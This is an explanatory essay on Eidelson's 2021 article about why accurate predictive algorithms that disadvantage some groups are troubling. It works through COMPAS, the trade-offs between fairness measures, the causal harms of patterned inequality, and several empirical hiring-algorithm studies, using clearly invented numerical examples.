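# Benjamin Eidelson's "Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction" (2021)

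## The question: what is wrong with accurate predictions that differ by group?

*Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* is a 2021 article by Benjamin Eidelson, a philosopher of discrimination law who was then an assistant professor at Harvard Law School. It is about predictive algorithms, which are formulas that a computer builds by searching past records for patterns. Lenders, courts and employers use them to predict outcomes such as a missed loan payment or a new arrest. The algorithms tend to predict bad outcomes more often for members of disadvantaged groups, and Eidelson asks why that should trouble anyone when the predictions are accurate. He first presented the argument in a keynote at a workshop on algorithmic fairness at the University of Copenhagen in November 2020. The *American Journal of Law and Equality* published the article in its first issue,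 along with a reply by Deborah Hellman, the legal scholar whose rival explanation he disputes.

### The COMPAS dispute

Much of the writing on algorithmic fairness goes back to a dispute over COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Judges consult the scores when they decide on bail or a sentence. COMPAS does not use race as an input. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what those defendants did over the next two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending and counted a new arrest in that period as reoffending, as it explains in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

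Of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, 805 (45 percent) had a score above 4. Of the 1,488 white defendants who had no new arrest, 349 (23 percent) did. These percentages are false positive rates, meaning the share of people without the predicted outcome who were wrongly predicted to have it. Among defendants who did reoffend, the opposite mistake was more common for white defendants, 48 percent of whom had low scores, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

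Northpointe defended its product with a different measure. Among defendants with scores above 4, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge could read the score in about the same way for either group. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to a defendant it has wrongly marked as a future criminal. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error had raised the overall reoffending rate in the underlying data from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. But the error had little effect on the false positive rates, and the gap between the groups remains when it is corrected.

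### Why an equally accurate score makes unequal errors

Both sides could be right because the two groups had different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) reports base rates of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants in the Broward County data, though both figures are presumably somewhat too high because of the processing error.

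In an invented example, everyone in two groups of 1,000 people gets a score of either high or low. In both groups, 70 percent of people with a high score reoffend, as do 30 percent of those with a low score. Statisticians call such a score calibrated because people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 500 | 250 |
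| ...who reoffend | 350 (70%) | 175 (70%) |
| ...who do not reoffend | 150 | 75 |
| People with a low score | 500 | 750 |
| ...who reoffend | 150 (30%) | 225 (30%) |
| ...who do not reoffend | 350 | 525 |
| Base rate | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Correct predictions | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |

The score is right equally often in both groups, and a given score indicates the same chance of reoffending in both. Yet among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get a high score as those in group B. This happens because group A has more people with high scores. In each group, three in ten high scorers will not reoffend, so group A has twice as many false alarms among a smaller number of people who will not reoffend.

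The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate differently, as the share of wrong predictions among everyone predicted to have the trait. Under that definition, the two invented groups have the same rate, 30 percent, and COMPAS's rate is slightly higher for white defendants (41 percent) than for Black defendants (37 percent). ProPublica's complaint only makes sense under the definition given earlier, which is the usual one.

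Chouldechova derives the general relation. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for the share of people predicted to reoffend who do so, and FNR for the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The false positive rate is then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For group A this gives 1 × 3/7 × 0.70, or 30 percent, and for group B it gives 2/3 × 3/7 × 0.4375, or 12.5 percent. If PPV is the same in two groups and *p* is not, the groups must differ in FPR, in FNR, or in both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores with any number of levels. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who don't. A score can meet all three only if prediction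 is perfect or the base rates are equal. The theorem applies to a judge's private estimates as well as to a computer's.

Eidelson concludes that unequal errors of this kind are not a sign that an algorithm is malfunctioning, because any algorithm designed to be right as often as possible will produce them. This is a little stronger than the mathematics supports. Chouldechova's equation implies that at least one error rate must differ between the groups, but it leaves open which group has the higher false positive rate, since a high enough false negative rate could offset a high base rate. Eidelson therefore also relies on the claim that members of a disadvantaged group will more often have the characteristics associated with a bad outcome, even when they never experience that outcome. This claim is plausible and fits Broward County, but it is an empirical generalization that the equation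 does not prove.

### Three sources of disparity

So far we have accepted the data without question. But predictions can differ by group for different reasons, and Eidelson's question arises for only one of them.

Sometimes the data misrepresent the facts. Nobody has a list of who committed which crimes, so developers of risk scores use arrests instead. Mayson points out in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that arrests are only loosely connected to crime. In the FBI's figures for 2017, police cleared fewer than half of violent offenses and fewer than a fifth of property offenses by arrest. The connection is also looser for some people than for others. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black users far more often. When Mayson was a public defender in New Orleans, she could infer almost nothing about a Black man from three past arrests, because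 police there constantly arrested Black men over trivial things, whereas three arrests in a white man's past were a bad sign. A formula with no access to race would score the two men alike and so overstate the Black man's relative risk. The same concern applies to the COMPAS figures, since ProPublica also counted arrests. The two sides were arguing about how well the score predicts arrest, and a score can be calibrated for arrest without being calibrated for crime.

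In other cases the records are correct but the developers have chosen the wrong thing to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used program that picks out patients for extra care. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted medical costs. It did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients therefore had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the researchers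 trained a new formula to predict costs, and 26.7 percent when they trained one to predict chronic conditions.

Eidelson grants all of this. He mentions the skew in arrests and the hospital program in a footnote, and says that a significant part of the disparities surely comes from data that make disadvantaged people look riskier than they are. In such cases, the algorithm either predicts its target inaccurately or has a target that differs from what its users meant to predict. Better data or a better target would at least reduce these failures.

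Eidelson focuses on accurate data about an unequal society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank that uses a formula to predict repayment from wealth and income. Because the average Black American has less wealth and a lower income than the average white American, the formula will score Black applicants lower on average, even without any record of their race. If the income figures are right and income does bear on repayment, there is no error to correct. Eidelson argues that if an algorithm were no more pessimistic about disadvantaged people than about others, either the algorithm would be distorted or the supposed disadvantage would not be a disadvantage.

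Eidelson says that "another significant portion" of the disparity in real systems is of this last kind. He thinks this should be uncontroversial, since an unjust society could hardly produce anything else. He doesn't measure that portion, and for crime it may be impossible to measure. Mayson takes no position on whether the higher arrest rates for violence among Black defendants in Broward County reflect more offending or different enforcement, and she warns that the two will sometimes be impossible to separate. COMPAS therefore illustrates the arithmetic well but is a rather poor example of the problem Eidelson has in mind. Lending and hiring are better examples because income and job performance are easier to observe than crime, though a supervisor's rating can also be biased.

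### Merit and discrimination

Eidelson uses "merit" in a thin sense, taken from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whatever attributes serve the purpose of a position or good. These are the attributes that an accurate procedure selects for. For a loan, merit is the ability to repay, and for the hospital program it would be severe illness. The word implies nothing about a person's worth or what anyone deserves. Eidelson accepts the selection criteria and objects on other grounds, whereas a familiar objection to a selection procedure is that its criteria don't measure anything worthwhile.

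He also uses two ideas from discrimination law. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as rejecting a job applicant because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is using, without adequate justification, a neutral criterion that disproportionately excludes a protected group. A hiring test on which white applicants tend to score higher than Black applicants may be an example, depending on whether the employer can justify it.

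The rule has a weaker and a stronger version, which require different justifications. Under the weaker version, which Eidelson describes in a footnote, the employer has to show that the test is the best way to serve its ordinary goals, such as efficiency. Under the stronger version, the gain must also be large enough to justify the harm of excluding so many members of the group. An accurate algorithm should easily satisfy the weaker version, since its owner can point to its accuracy. Only the stronger version can count against a procedure that does its job well, and it requires some account of what the harm is.

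### The thesis

Eidelson's central question is whether group disparities give a decisionmaker a reason to discount accurate predictions, and so to treat some people differently even though they are equally likely to have the predicted outcome. He argues that they do. A decisionmaker can discount predictions without changing the formula that produces them. Eidelson cites an argument by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and several co-authors that a decisionmaker who cares about the makeup of the selected group should keep the most accurate estimates available and change how they are used, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each group. A separate cutoff for each race looks like direct discrimination, as defined above, against whoever faces the higher cutoff. Eidelson acknowledges that some justices of the US Supreme Court, perhaps a majority, would object to any concerted effort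 by the state to alter racial patterns. He thinks they are profoundly mistaken and sets their view aside, making a moral argument rather than predicting what American courts would allow.

Mayson starts from much the same diagnosis but draws a different lesson. She would leave accurate risk estimates alone and change the response to them, offering high-risk people support instead of restraining them, as the system does now. That remedy suits criminal justice, where the state decides what a high score leads to. It is harder to apply to jobs or university places, because giving a place to one candidate means denying it to another.

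Eidelson objects to the social effects of accurate selection. Patterned inequality is inequality in status, resources or opportunity that follows a socially salient trait such as race or gender. Eidelson argues that it causes a great deal of misery and injustice, whatever its origin, and that procedures that accurately select for merit reproduce it and often make it worse. His objection would apply even to an all-knowing employer who picked the people who would do the job best, if they were disproportionately white and male.

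Eidelson doubts that accurate selection wrongs a rejected applicant merely because a past wrong helps to explain the result. Hellman, by contrast, holds that accurate selection can wrong a person by compounding an injustice that person has already suffered. Eidelson does believe that some common forms of discrimination seriously wrong individuals, and much of his earlier work is about the disrespect involved in them.

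The article relies on three kinds of support. Eidelson's claim that patterned inequality does harm rests on causal claims about how societies work, which he mostly takes from other scholars and which evidence could overturn. His claim that accurate selection repeats the pattern is statistical, and depends on how merit is distributed and how well anyone can predict it. His doubts about Hellman's view rest on judgments about imagined cases, including a prisoner with a history of child abuse and a shop whose rival has just been robbed. The objection to patterned inequality doesn't depend on those judgments, and a reader could share his doubts about Hellman's view while rejecting the causal claims.

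## The causal argument: how inequality that follows race and gender does harm

Eidelson's objection to accurate selection depends on the premise that inequality does more harm when it follows race or gender. Two countries could have the same distribution of income but differ in who is poor. In one, poverty has no connection with any visible trait. In the other, most poor people are Black and most rich people are white. Eidelson thinks the second country will have more misery and less equality of opportunity. His explanation, which takes a few pages, draws chiefly on the economist Glenn Loury, the legal scholar Samuel Bagenstos and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. He offers no data of his own.

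### Self-confirming stereotypes

If skin color correlates with schooling or training, which are harder to check, employers can easily use it to guess at them, even though skin color in itself is no evidence of skill. People who expect employers to guess this way will adjust, for instance by skipping training that employers won't credit, and this keeps the correlation going.

Suppose a course costs a worker $3,000 and a skilled job pays $10,000 more than an unskilled one. Employers can't tell for certain who is trained, so they rely partly on their beliefs about the applicant's group. If trained applicants from group A have a 60 percent chance of getting a skilled job, the course is worth $6,000 to them and they take it. If trained applicants from group B have a 20 percent chance, the course is worth $2,000 and they don't. Employers will then find that few people in group B have training,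 just as they believed. This can happen even if the two groups started with identical abilities and nobody reasoned badly.

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, looked for a related effect in 34 stores of a French grocery chain. They followed 204 new cashiers over 4,371 working days. A computer program set the cashiers' shifts, so chance largely determined which managers they worked under on a given day. The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how much more quickly a person sorts words when North African names share a side of the screen with words like "incompetent" than when French names do. The researchers compared how minority cashiers (those with North African or sub-Saharan African names) and other cashiers performed under more and less biased managers. Bad management should affect all cashiers, so this comparison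 separates it from bias.

When a manager's bias score was one standard deviation higher, minority cashiers were absent about one percentage point more often, against an average of 1.6 percent. They also scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, against an average of 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. Overall, minority cashiers served about as many customers a day as the others, but under unbiased managers they served 9 percent more. Glover and colleagues suspect that the chain held minority applicants to a higher standard because bias on the shop floor made minority cashiers look less productive than they were. They found little sign that biased managers were hostile to minority cashiers. The managers seem mostly to have interacted with them less.

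This is good evidence that low expectations can lower performance, but it only partly supports the loop that Eidelson describes. In that loop, people acquire fewer skills because they foresee how employers will sort them. The cashiers had the same skills from day to day, and the researchers say that their method could not detect slower skill growth. They also didn't know who got a second contract, so they couldn't follow the effect into later careers. The managers' associations also did not accurately describe the workers they supervised, whereas Eidelson is most interested in stereotypes that have become true.

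### Isolation and linked fates

American neighborhoods and social networks divide sharply by race, so one person's bad luck tends to hurt others of the same race. A woman who loses her job can no longer tell her neighbors about openings at the company. If the same job losses fell on people scattered across the country, each would still have employed friends. Eidelson therefore expects concentrated disadvantage to do more damage than the sum of the individual losses. Where legal work is scarce, people also have more reason to steal or sell drugs. And every setback makes the group's average record look worse, which strengthens stereotypes about the group.

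In *Changing Opportunity* (2024), Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues tested something close to this with census and tax records for 57 million Americans born between 1978 and 1992. They related children's household income at age 27 to the employment rate among parents in the community where the children grew up, defining a community as people of the same race and class in the same county. Children had higher incomes at that age where the parental employment rate had risen, even when their own parents' employment had not changed.

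A local boom might simply have helped parents and children alike, so the researchers looked at families that moved. Children who moved to an improving community before the age of 8 gained much more than those who made the same move between 13 and 17, as one would expect if growing up there makes the difference. To separate the effects of money and personal contact, the researchers compared children in adjacent school grades, who share schools and local tax revenue but are much less often friends than classmates in the same grade. The team's plain-language summary, Opportunity Insights' *Changing Opportunity* (2024), reports that employment among the parents of children in the same grade mattered most. Outcomes for low-income white children depended only on employment among low-income white parents, while outcomes for Black children depended largely on employment among Black parents. White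 parents' employment mattered for Black children only in places with more contact between the races, as measured by intermarriage.

This evidence comes closer to a direct test of Eidelson's causal claims than anything else considered here, and it mostly supports them. But employment is only a stand-in. Marriage and death rates in a community also predict how its children do, so it is unclear which feature of community life is responsible.

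The findings also complicate his argument. Low-income white children did worse because employment fell among low-income white parents, so isolation by class does the same kind of damage without any racial pattern. Linked fates can also help people as well as harm them. Among children born in 1978 to the poorest fifth of families, Black children were 14.7 percentage points more likely than white children to remain in the poorest fifth as adults. Among those born in 1992, the difference was 4.1 points. Large racial gaps in income remain, but the cycle evidently does not take centuries to weaken.

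### Stigma

Race also has a cultural meaning, which Eidelson describes using the sociologist Erving Goffman's term "stigma", a mark that discredits whoever bears it. Stigma distorts judgment when the facts are ambiguous. Because of old images of Black people as criminals, a well-meaning police officer may see a threat in a Black man's behavior that he would not see in a white man's. Stigma therefore spreads stereotypes further than the underlying correlation justifies.

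Eidelson argues that patterned inequality also reduces public sympathy. When misfortune falls mainly on a stigmatized group, he says, other people accept it as normal or blame the victims, and there is less pressure on anyone to help. His example is the harsh American response to crack cocaine in Black communities, compared with the response to opioids in white ones. The contrast is suggestive, but the opioid epidemic also came later and began largely with drugs that doctors had prescribed. Eidelson offers no evidence that would separate the effect of race from the effects of these other differences, and this mechanism has the least support of his three.

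### Why he says "pattern"

Many readers would call this subordination or oppression, and Eidelson does not object. He avoids those words because they come from verbs and so suggest that somebody did the subordinating. The word "pattern" describes a state of affairs, whatever produced it. It also keeps attention on individuals, since a pattern consists of particular people and the positions they hold. The political theorist Iris Marion Young had used the phrase "patterned inequality" in 2001, but she thought a claim of structural injustice also required a plausible story about how social structures account for the pattern. Eidelson's case for reform depends only on the pattern and its effects.

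He describes race first and says that gender works somewhat differently. Parents don't pass on gender as they pass on race, and women mostly live among men, so a disadvantage that women suffer does not pile up in separate neighborhoods over generations. Isolation therefore does much less of the work. Stereotypes and social meanings still operate. If employers expect women to leave when they have children, they may give women less responsibility, and women who foresee this may choose other careers. Eidelson often mentions race and gender together for brevity, but the evidence on neighborhoods does little to support the case for gender. (It isn't entirely irrelevant, since Opportunity Insights reports that changes in parental employment have the greatest effect on children of the same race and gender.)

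### Discrimination law as a way to change the pattern

Eidelson reads three policies as attempts to break up the pattern. A ban on direct discrimination encourages people other than white men to apply, and a ban on indirect discrimination removes some tests that would have screened them out. Affirmative action gives some weight to the makeup of the workforce or student body. Under all three, more members of disadvantaged groups get positions than if nobody had considered the pattern. They gain income and contacts that can also help other people, and their colleagues see evidence against the stereotypes.

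Eidelson thinks the more common explanation of discrimination law, that it exists to stop employers from misjudging people, is incomplete, although he agrees that the law often does stop them. In an unequal society, race and sex will often correlate with qualifications, and integrating a workplace sometimes costs the employer money. The law forbids discrimination in those cases too, and reducing patterned inequality would be a reason to do so.

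Eidelson adds that if the pattern is the problem, a change in the pattern is a solution. This is too quick, because a racial pattern can weaken when other people become poorer, and someone who objects to the pattern partly because of the misery it causes should not count that as much of a success. Among people who grew up in low-income families, the gap in annual income between white and Black people was about $3,500 smaller for those born in 1992 than for those born in 1978. In Opportunity Insights' figures, roughly $2,000 of that change came from a fall in white incomes and $1,400 from a rise in Black incomes.

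Eidelson makes a moral argument for these policies, and US law has moved further from it since he wrote. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June, and the U.S. Department of Education has issued a similar rule. The Department of Health and Human Services did the same in July, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). Employment falls mainly under Title VII of the act. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into that title in 1991, so an agency can decline to enforce it but cannot repeal it.

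### What the justification commits him to

On this account, discrimination law protects particular people because what happens to them affects how closely inequality follows race and gender. Someone from an unprotected group may be just as poor, or have suffered as serious a wrong, and get no help from the law. Eidelson accepts this because helping that person would not reduce patterned inequality, not because he thinks the person deserves less.

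The case for reform also doesn't depend on how the inequality arose. Eidelson believes that centuries of oppression produced the racial pattern in the United States. But if the same stereotypes and disadvantages had arisen innocently, they would do the same harm, and the reasons to reduce them would be just as strong. The argument avoids Justice Antonin Scalia's objection that there can be no "creditor or a debtor race" under the Constitution, because it doesn't claim that anyone owes a debt. Anyone who thinks the country does owe Black Americans a debt will therefore need a separate argument for it.

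The argument's riskiest commitment is that it supports policies only if they actually reduce patterned inequality. Eidelson imagines a bank that lends only to applicants who are very likely to repay, and so makes few loans to Black applicants. If the bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers defaulted and lost their homes, they might end up worse off than if the bank had turned them down. If this set back the effort to reduce patterned inequality overall, Eidelson's argument would favor the original criteria, even though they produce a larger racial disparity in lending.

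The example has no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a borrower who keeps the house gains $40,000 in wealth, and one who defaults loses $60,000. If 20 percent of the new borrowers default, they gain $20,000 each on average. At 40 percent they break even, and at 50 percent they lose $10,000 each. The bank's own break-even point may be far lower, say 5 percent. Between 5 and 40 percent, the bank has a financial reason to refuse loans that would benefit the borrowers as a group, and this is the range where Eidelson's argument bears on what the bank should do. The real calculation would be harder. If fates are linked, a cluster of foreclosures also hurts the neighbors, and a high default rate may confirm lenders' stereotypes, so the bank might have to stop relaxing its criteria well before defaults reach 40 percent.

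Similar doubts apply to integration generally. Eidelson says in a footnote that it does not inevitably achieve its aims, and cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby's *Integration, Inequality, and Imperatives of Justice* (2014). Madva explains Shelby's position in *Integration, Community, and the Medical Model of Social Injustice*. According to Madva, Shelby argues that poor Black Americans have a right to decent schools, jobs and health care where they already live. Shelby thinks it is unjust to offer these only to those who move to mostly white neighborhoods, where they would leave friends and relatives behind and might face hostility. He would enforce the laws against housing discrimination, put resources into Black neighborhoods, and let people choose where to live.

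Madva leans toward Shelby's approach but thinks Shelby treats the evidence unfairly, for example by counting disappointing results from mixed-income housing as evidence against racial integration. Poama (2017), in *Staying in or moving out?*, also considers the rejection of integration a weakness in Shelby's theory. Madva judges the evidence stronger for integrating schools and workplaces than for integrating neighborhoods. This helps Eidelson, whose examples are mostly about jobs and education.

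Shelby's objection about rights would stand even if integration worked, since it concerns what people can fairly be asked to give up. As for results, Eidelson's argument does not require integration to come first. If investment in Black neighborhoods reduced the pattern faster than changes in hiring, his reasoning would favor the investment. Opportunity Insights suggests trying both approaches, by building connections between communities and by directing programs to communities with little mobility, but says its results do not identify specific interventions that work.

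## The statistical argument: why accurate selection repeats the existing pattern

The harms of patterned inequality count against an algorithm only if using it keeps the pattern going. Eidelson argues, in under two pages and without figures, that accurate selection does this.

Eidelson argues that disadvantaged groups would usually get less than their share of the jobs even if an employer knew how well every applicant would do the job and hired the best. This is because their members, and often their parents, have had worse opportunities. Real employers can only hire the applicants who look most promising, and Eidelson thinks this reduces a disadvantaged group's share even further. The group's best members tend to have less in common with other top performers and more in common with weaker ones. Their success therefore looks less likely, so an employer who picks the most promising applicants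 will pass them over more often.

Mayson blames "the nature of prediction itself" for racial inequality in risk assessment, since every prediction uses the past to guess the future. Eidelson's first claim goes further, because the pattern persists even with his ideal employer, who doesn't have to guess.

### Testing the claims with numbers

An invented example makes both claims easier to test. Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for 58 places. Merit follows a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B. The groups overlap a good deal, so about 31 percent of group B have more merit than the average member of group A.

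An employer who knew everyone's merit would take all the applicants above 1.5. That is 6.7 percent of group A, or about 53 people, and 2.3 percent of group B, or four or five people. Group B makes up 20 percent of the applicants but gets 7.8 percent of the places, as the first claim predicts. The shortfall would be smaller if the employer were less selective. With 500 places, group B would get about 14 percent.

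The first claim also depends on how much merit varies within each group. If the standard deviation in group B were 1.33, the same proportion of each group would be above 1.5, and group B would get its full share despite its lower average. Eidelson says only that disadvantaged groups will "usually" fall short, which allows for such cases.

Now suppose the employer has to predict merit. The predictions account for half the variance in merit within each group and reflect the whole difference between the group averages, as they could if they were based on facts such as schooling and neighborhood that differ between the groups. On average, each prediction then lies halfway between a person's true merit and their group's average. Someone from group A with a merit of 2 gets a prediction of 1 on average, while someone from group B with the same merit gets 0.75. Group B's share of the places falls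 to 4.9 percent, consistent with the second claim. If the predictions account for only a quarter of the variance, it falls to 2.3 percent. An employer who knew only each applicant's group would take nobody from group B.

The second claim fails if the employer uses a different kind of evidence. Suppose everyone takes a test that is just as noisy, but whose errors are unrelated to group, and the employer ranks people by their results alone. Someone with a merit of 2 scores 2 on average in either group. The random errors make the ranking a little more like a lottery, so group B gets 10.6 percent of the places, more than its share of the people with the most merit.

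| How the employer fills the 58 places | Group B's share | Average merit of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all applicants | 20% | −0.10 |
| The true best | 7.8% | 1.93 |
| Highest predictions, reflecting the full group gap | 4.9% | 1.36 |
| Highest results on the unbiased test | 10.6% | 1.35 |
| Highest predictions, with a separate cutoff for each group | 20% | 1.31 |
| Lottery among everyone with a prediction above 0.5 | 7.6% | 0.91 |

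The second claim depends on how much of the gap between the groups shows up in the predictions. For predictions that account for half the variance, the threshold is about 71 percent of the gap (the square root of one half). If more of the gap than that shows up, group B does worse than it would if the employer knew everyone's true merit, and if less does, group B does better. Eidelson doesn't separate these cases. His remark about who resembles whom fits the first case, and it is plausible for machine learning, which searches many variables for anything that improves prediction. But it is an empirical claim about the inputs, and it doesn't follow from the predictions being imperfect.

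An employer who replaced the most accurate predictions with the test would more than double group B's share and lower average merit by only 0.01 (last column of the table). Separate cutoffs would raise group B's share to 20 percent and lower average merit by about 0.04. These losses are small because the changes mostly swap people near the cutoff, who are about equally promising. The loss grows with the gap between the groups' averages. If group B's average were −1 instead of −0.5, separate cutoffs would lower average merit by about 0.13.

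Eidelson also says that accurate selection will "sustain or compound" the existing pattern. The example supports this only in part. If group B now holds 3 percent of these jobs, choosing the candidates who are truly best would raise its share to 7.8 percent, which would weaken the pattern. Whether an accurate procedure makes the pattern worse depends on the procedure it replaces.

### What hiring systems do in practice

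Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared two kinds of algorithm with the recruiters at a Fortune 500 company. They had records of 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters read the résumés and rejected 95 percent of applicants without an interview. About a tenth of the interviews led to a hire.

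The researchers first trained a conventional model on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They then used it to choose among the 39,947 later applicants, filling as many interviews as the recruiters had. Their second model gave a bonus for uncertainty. It ranked applicants by the high end of each person's range of likely estimates, so people unlike those in the company's records moved up the list. The idea is that a company should sometimes interview people it knows little about to learn how they do.

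| | Black or Hispanic | Women | Interviews that lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13% | 34% | unknown |
| Recruiters' choices | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploration model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. The researchers inferred what would have happened from similar applicants who were interviewed.

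On race, the conventional model had the effect Eidelson fears. It roughly tripled the hiring rate but more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, making its selections more racially unequal than those of the recruiters it would have replaced. However, it chose more women than the recruiters had. Women made up about a third of both applicants and hires at this company, so there was little gender gap in hiring for a model to reproduce.

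The exploration model chose a very different set of people with nearly as high a hiring rate. This resembles the invented example, where group B's share could double with almost no loss. The predictions were also weak. Given one interviewee who was hired and one who was not, the conventional model ranked the hired one higher 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When predictions are this weak, many applicants are nearly tied, and a company can choose among them in several ways with little loss. But the exploration model had access to race, ethnicity and gender. When the researchers removed these, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24 to 14 percent, which was still above the recruiters' share.

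We can't tell from this study how much of the racial disparity was accurate. It measures "quality" by whether an applicant was hired, which managers decide. If managers favored white applicants, the conventional model would have learned to predict that favoritism. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they had performance ratings for only 180 of the workers. Among these, the people recruiters would have preferred were less likely to get a top rating. Those the models scored higher tended to get better ratings, though the difference was not always statistically significant. This is some evidence that the models were tracking real ability, but the sample was small and unusual. The comparison was also retrospective, and the models could update only on people the recruiters had also interviewed, so a live system might behave differently.

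Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied a system in use at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023, they have first seen 100 candidates recommended by a model, whom they can consider or skip. They don't see names, photos or gender. The researchers analyzed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 and divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

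The ratio among the people recruiters contacted was 0.81 when they skipped the recommendations and 0.85 when they looked at them and then searched for themselves. The ratio among the model's top recommendations was 0.70. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the jobs, because recruiters chose which jobs to use the recommendations for, partly by how hard the job seemed. It is better to compare recruiters and the model on the same jobs. On the jobs where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the ratio was 0.71 among the model's top choices and 0.85 among the recruiters' final choices.

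The Danish model's selections were therefore more patterned than those of the recruiters using it, but again we can't say whether the model was accurate. The ratios compare the selected candidates with everyone in the database, qualified or not. Part of the gap, though probably not all of it, may reflect who has trained for which job. When the researchers limited the comparison to CVs in the same job category, women were still underrepresented among the people contacted in about 85 percent of the 87 categories. Jobindex also doesn't know who got the jobs. It trained the model on candidates' feedback about jobs that recruiters had suggested, so the model partly predicts interest in a job. There was no sign that contacting more women made the recruiters less successful, and the share of positive replies was, if anything, very slightly higher.

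The disparity in outcomes may also differ from the disparity in a model's selections. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites research by Megan Stevenson on Kentucky, where judges began to use risk scores in bail decisions. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. The same disparity could have arisen with a perfectly accurate score or a poor one.

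### Would a lottery do better?

In his abstract, Eidelson contrasts accurate selection with "more random, less merit-tracking procedures", which would not reproduce the pattern in the same way. A lottery is the obvious alternative, though he doesn't go on to recommend one. A draw among all applicants gives each group its proportional share on average. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, Black and Hispanic applicants would have received 13 percent of the interviews, compared with the 9.4 percent that recruiters gave them. But an open lottery ignores merit, so in the invented example, the people chosen would be slightly worse than the average member of group A.

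A partial lottery is a compromise in which the employer sets a minimum standard and draws at random from everyone who meets it. Suppose the employer in the example draws from everyone with a prediction above 0.5, which includes about 192 people from group A and 16 from group B. Group B's share of the places rises from 4.9 to 7.6 percent, while average merit falls from 1.36 to 0.91. This is a poor trade-off, because the unbiased test and separate cutoffs would each do more for group B with a small fraction of the loss in merit. The minimum standard relies on the same predictions, so most of group B never enters the draw. Restricting the draw to people just around the original cutoff would reduce average merit less, but it would also do less for group B.

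The case for a partial lottery has to rest on other advantages, such as giving everyone above the standard the same chance, whatever group they belong to. Separate cutoffs, by contrast, look like direct discrimination.

A lottery also loses little accuracy where the existing procedure can't tell borderline applicants apart. The company in *Hiring as Exploration* assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters approved far more people than others. If the recruiters were good at spotting talent, the stricter ones should have chosen people more likely to be hired, but Li and colleagues found no such difference. For borderline applicants, the recruiters may therefore have done no better than a lottery. Black applicants made up about 9 percent of the pool and 5 percent of those interviewed, so the recruiters also chose fewer of them than a lottery would have. A model could still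 do better than the recruiters or a lottery, because borderline applicants with high model scores were more likely to be hired than those with low scores.

A lottery would also give the company information about people it would otherwise never interview. The exploration model does this more deliberately, by favoring the people the company has most to learn about. Gaining this information seems a better reason for some randomness than the hope that a lottery alone will undo the pattern.

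Another option is to create more places. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare program does more good by reaching more people than by getting better at finding the neediest. Adding places would also help with patterned inequality, since a disadvantaged group's share tends to rise as selection becomes less strict. But this option suits welfare programs and universities better than an employer with one vacancy.

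### Is fairness the right thing to measure?

An accurate procedure can be fair, in the sense of judging everyone on their merits without favor or prejudice, and still repeat the existing pattern of inequality. Eidelson therefore finds it "unfortunate" that so much of the literature is about "algorithmic fairness". He thinks algorithms should have made it easier to see that the case against discrimination never depended much on fairness in this sense.

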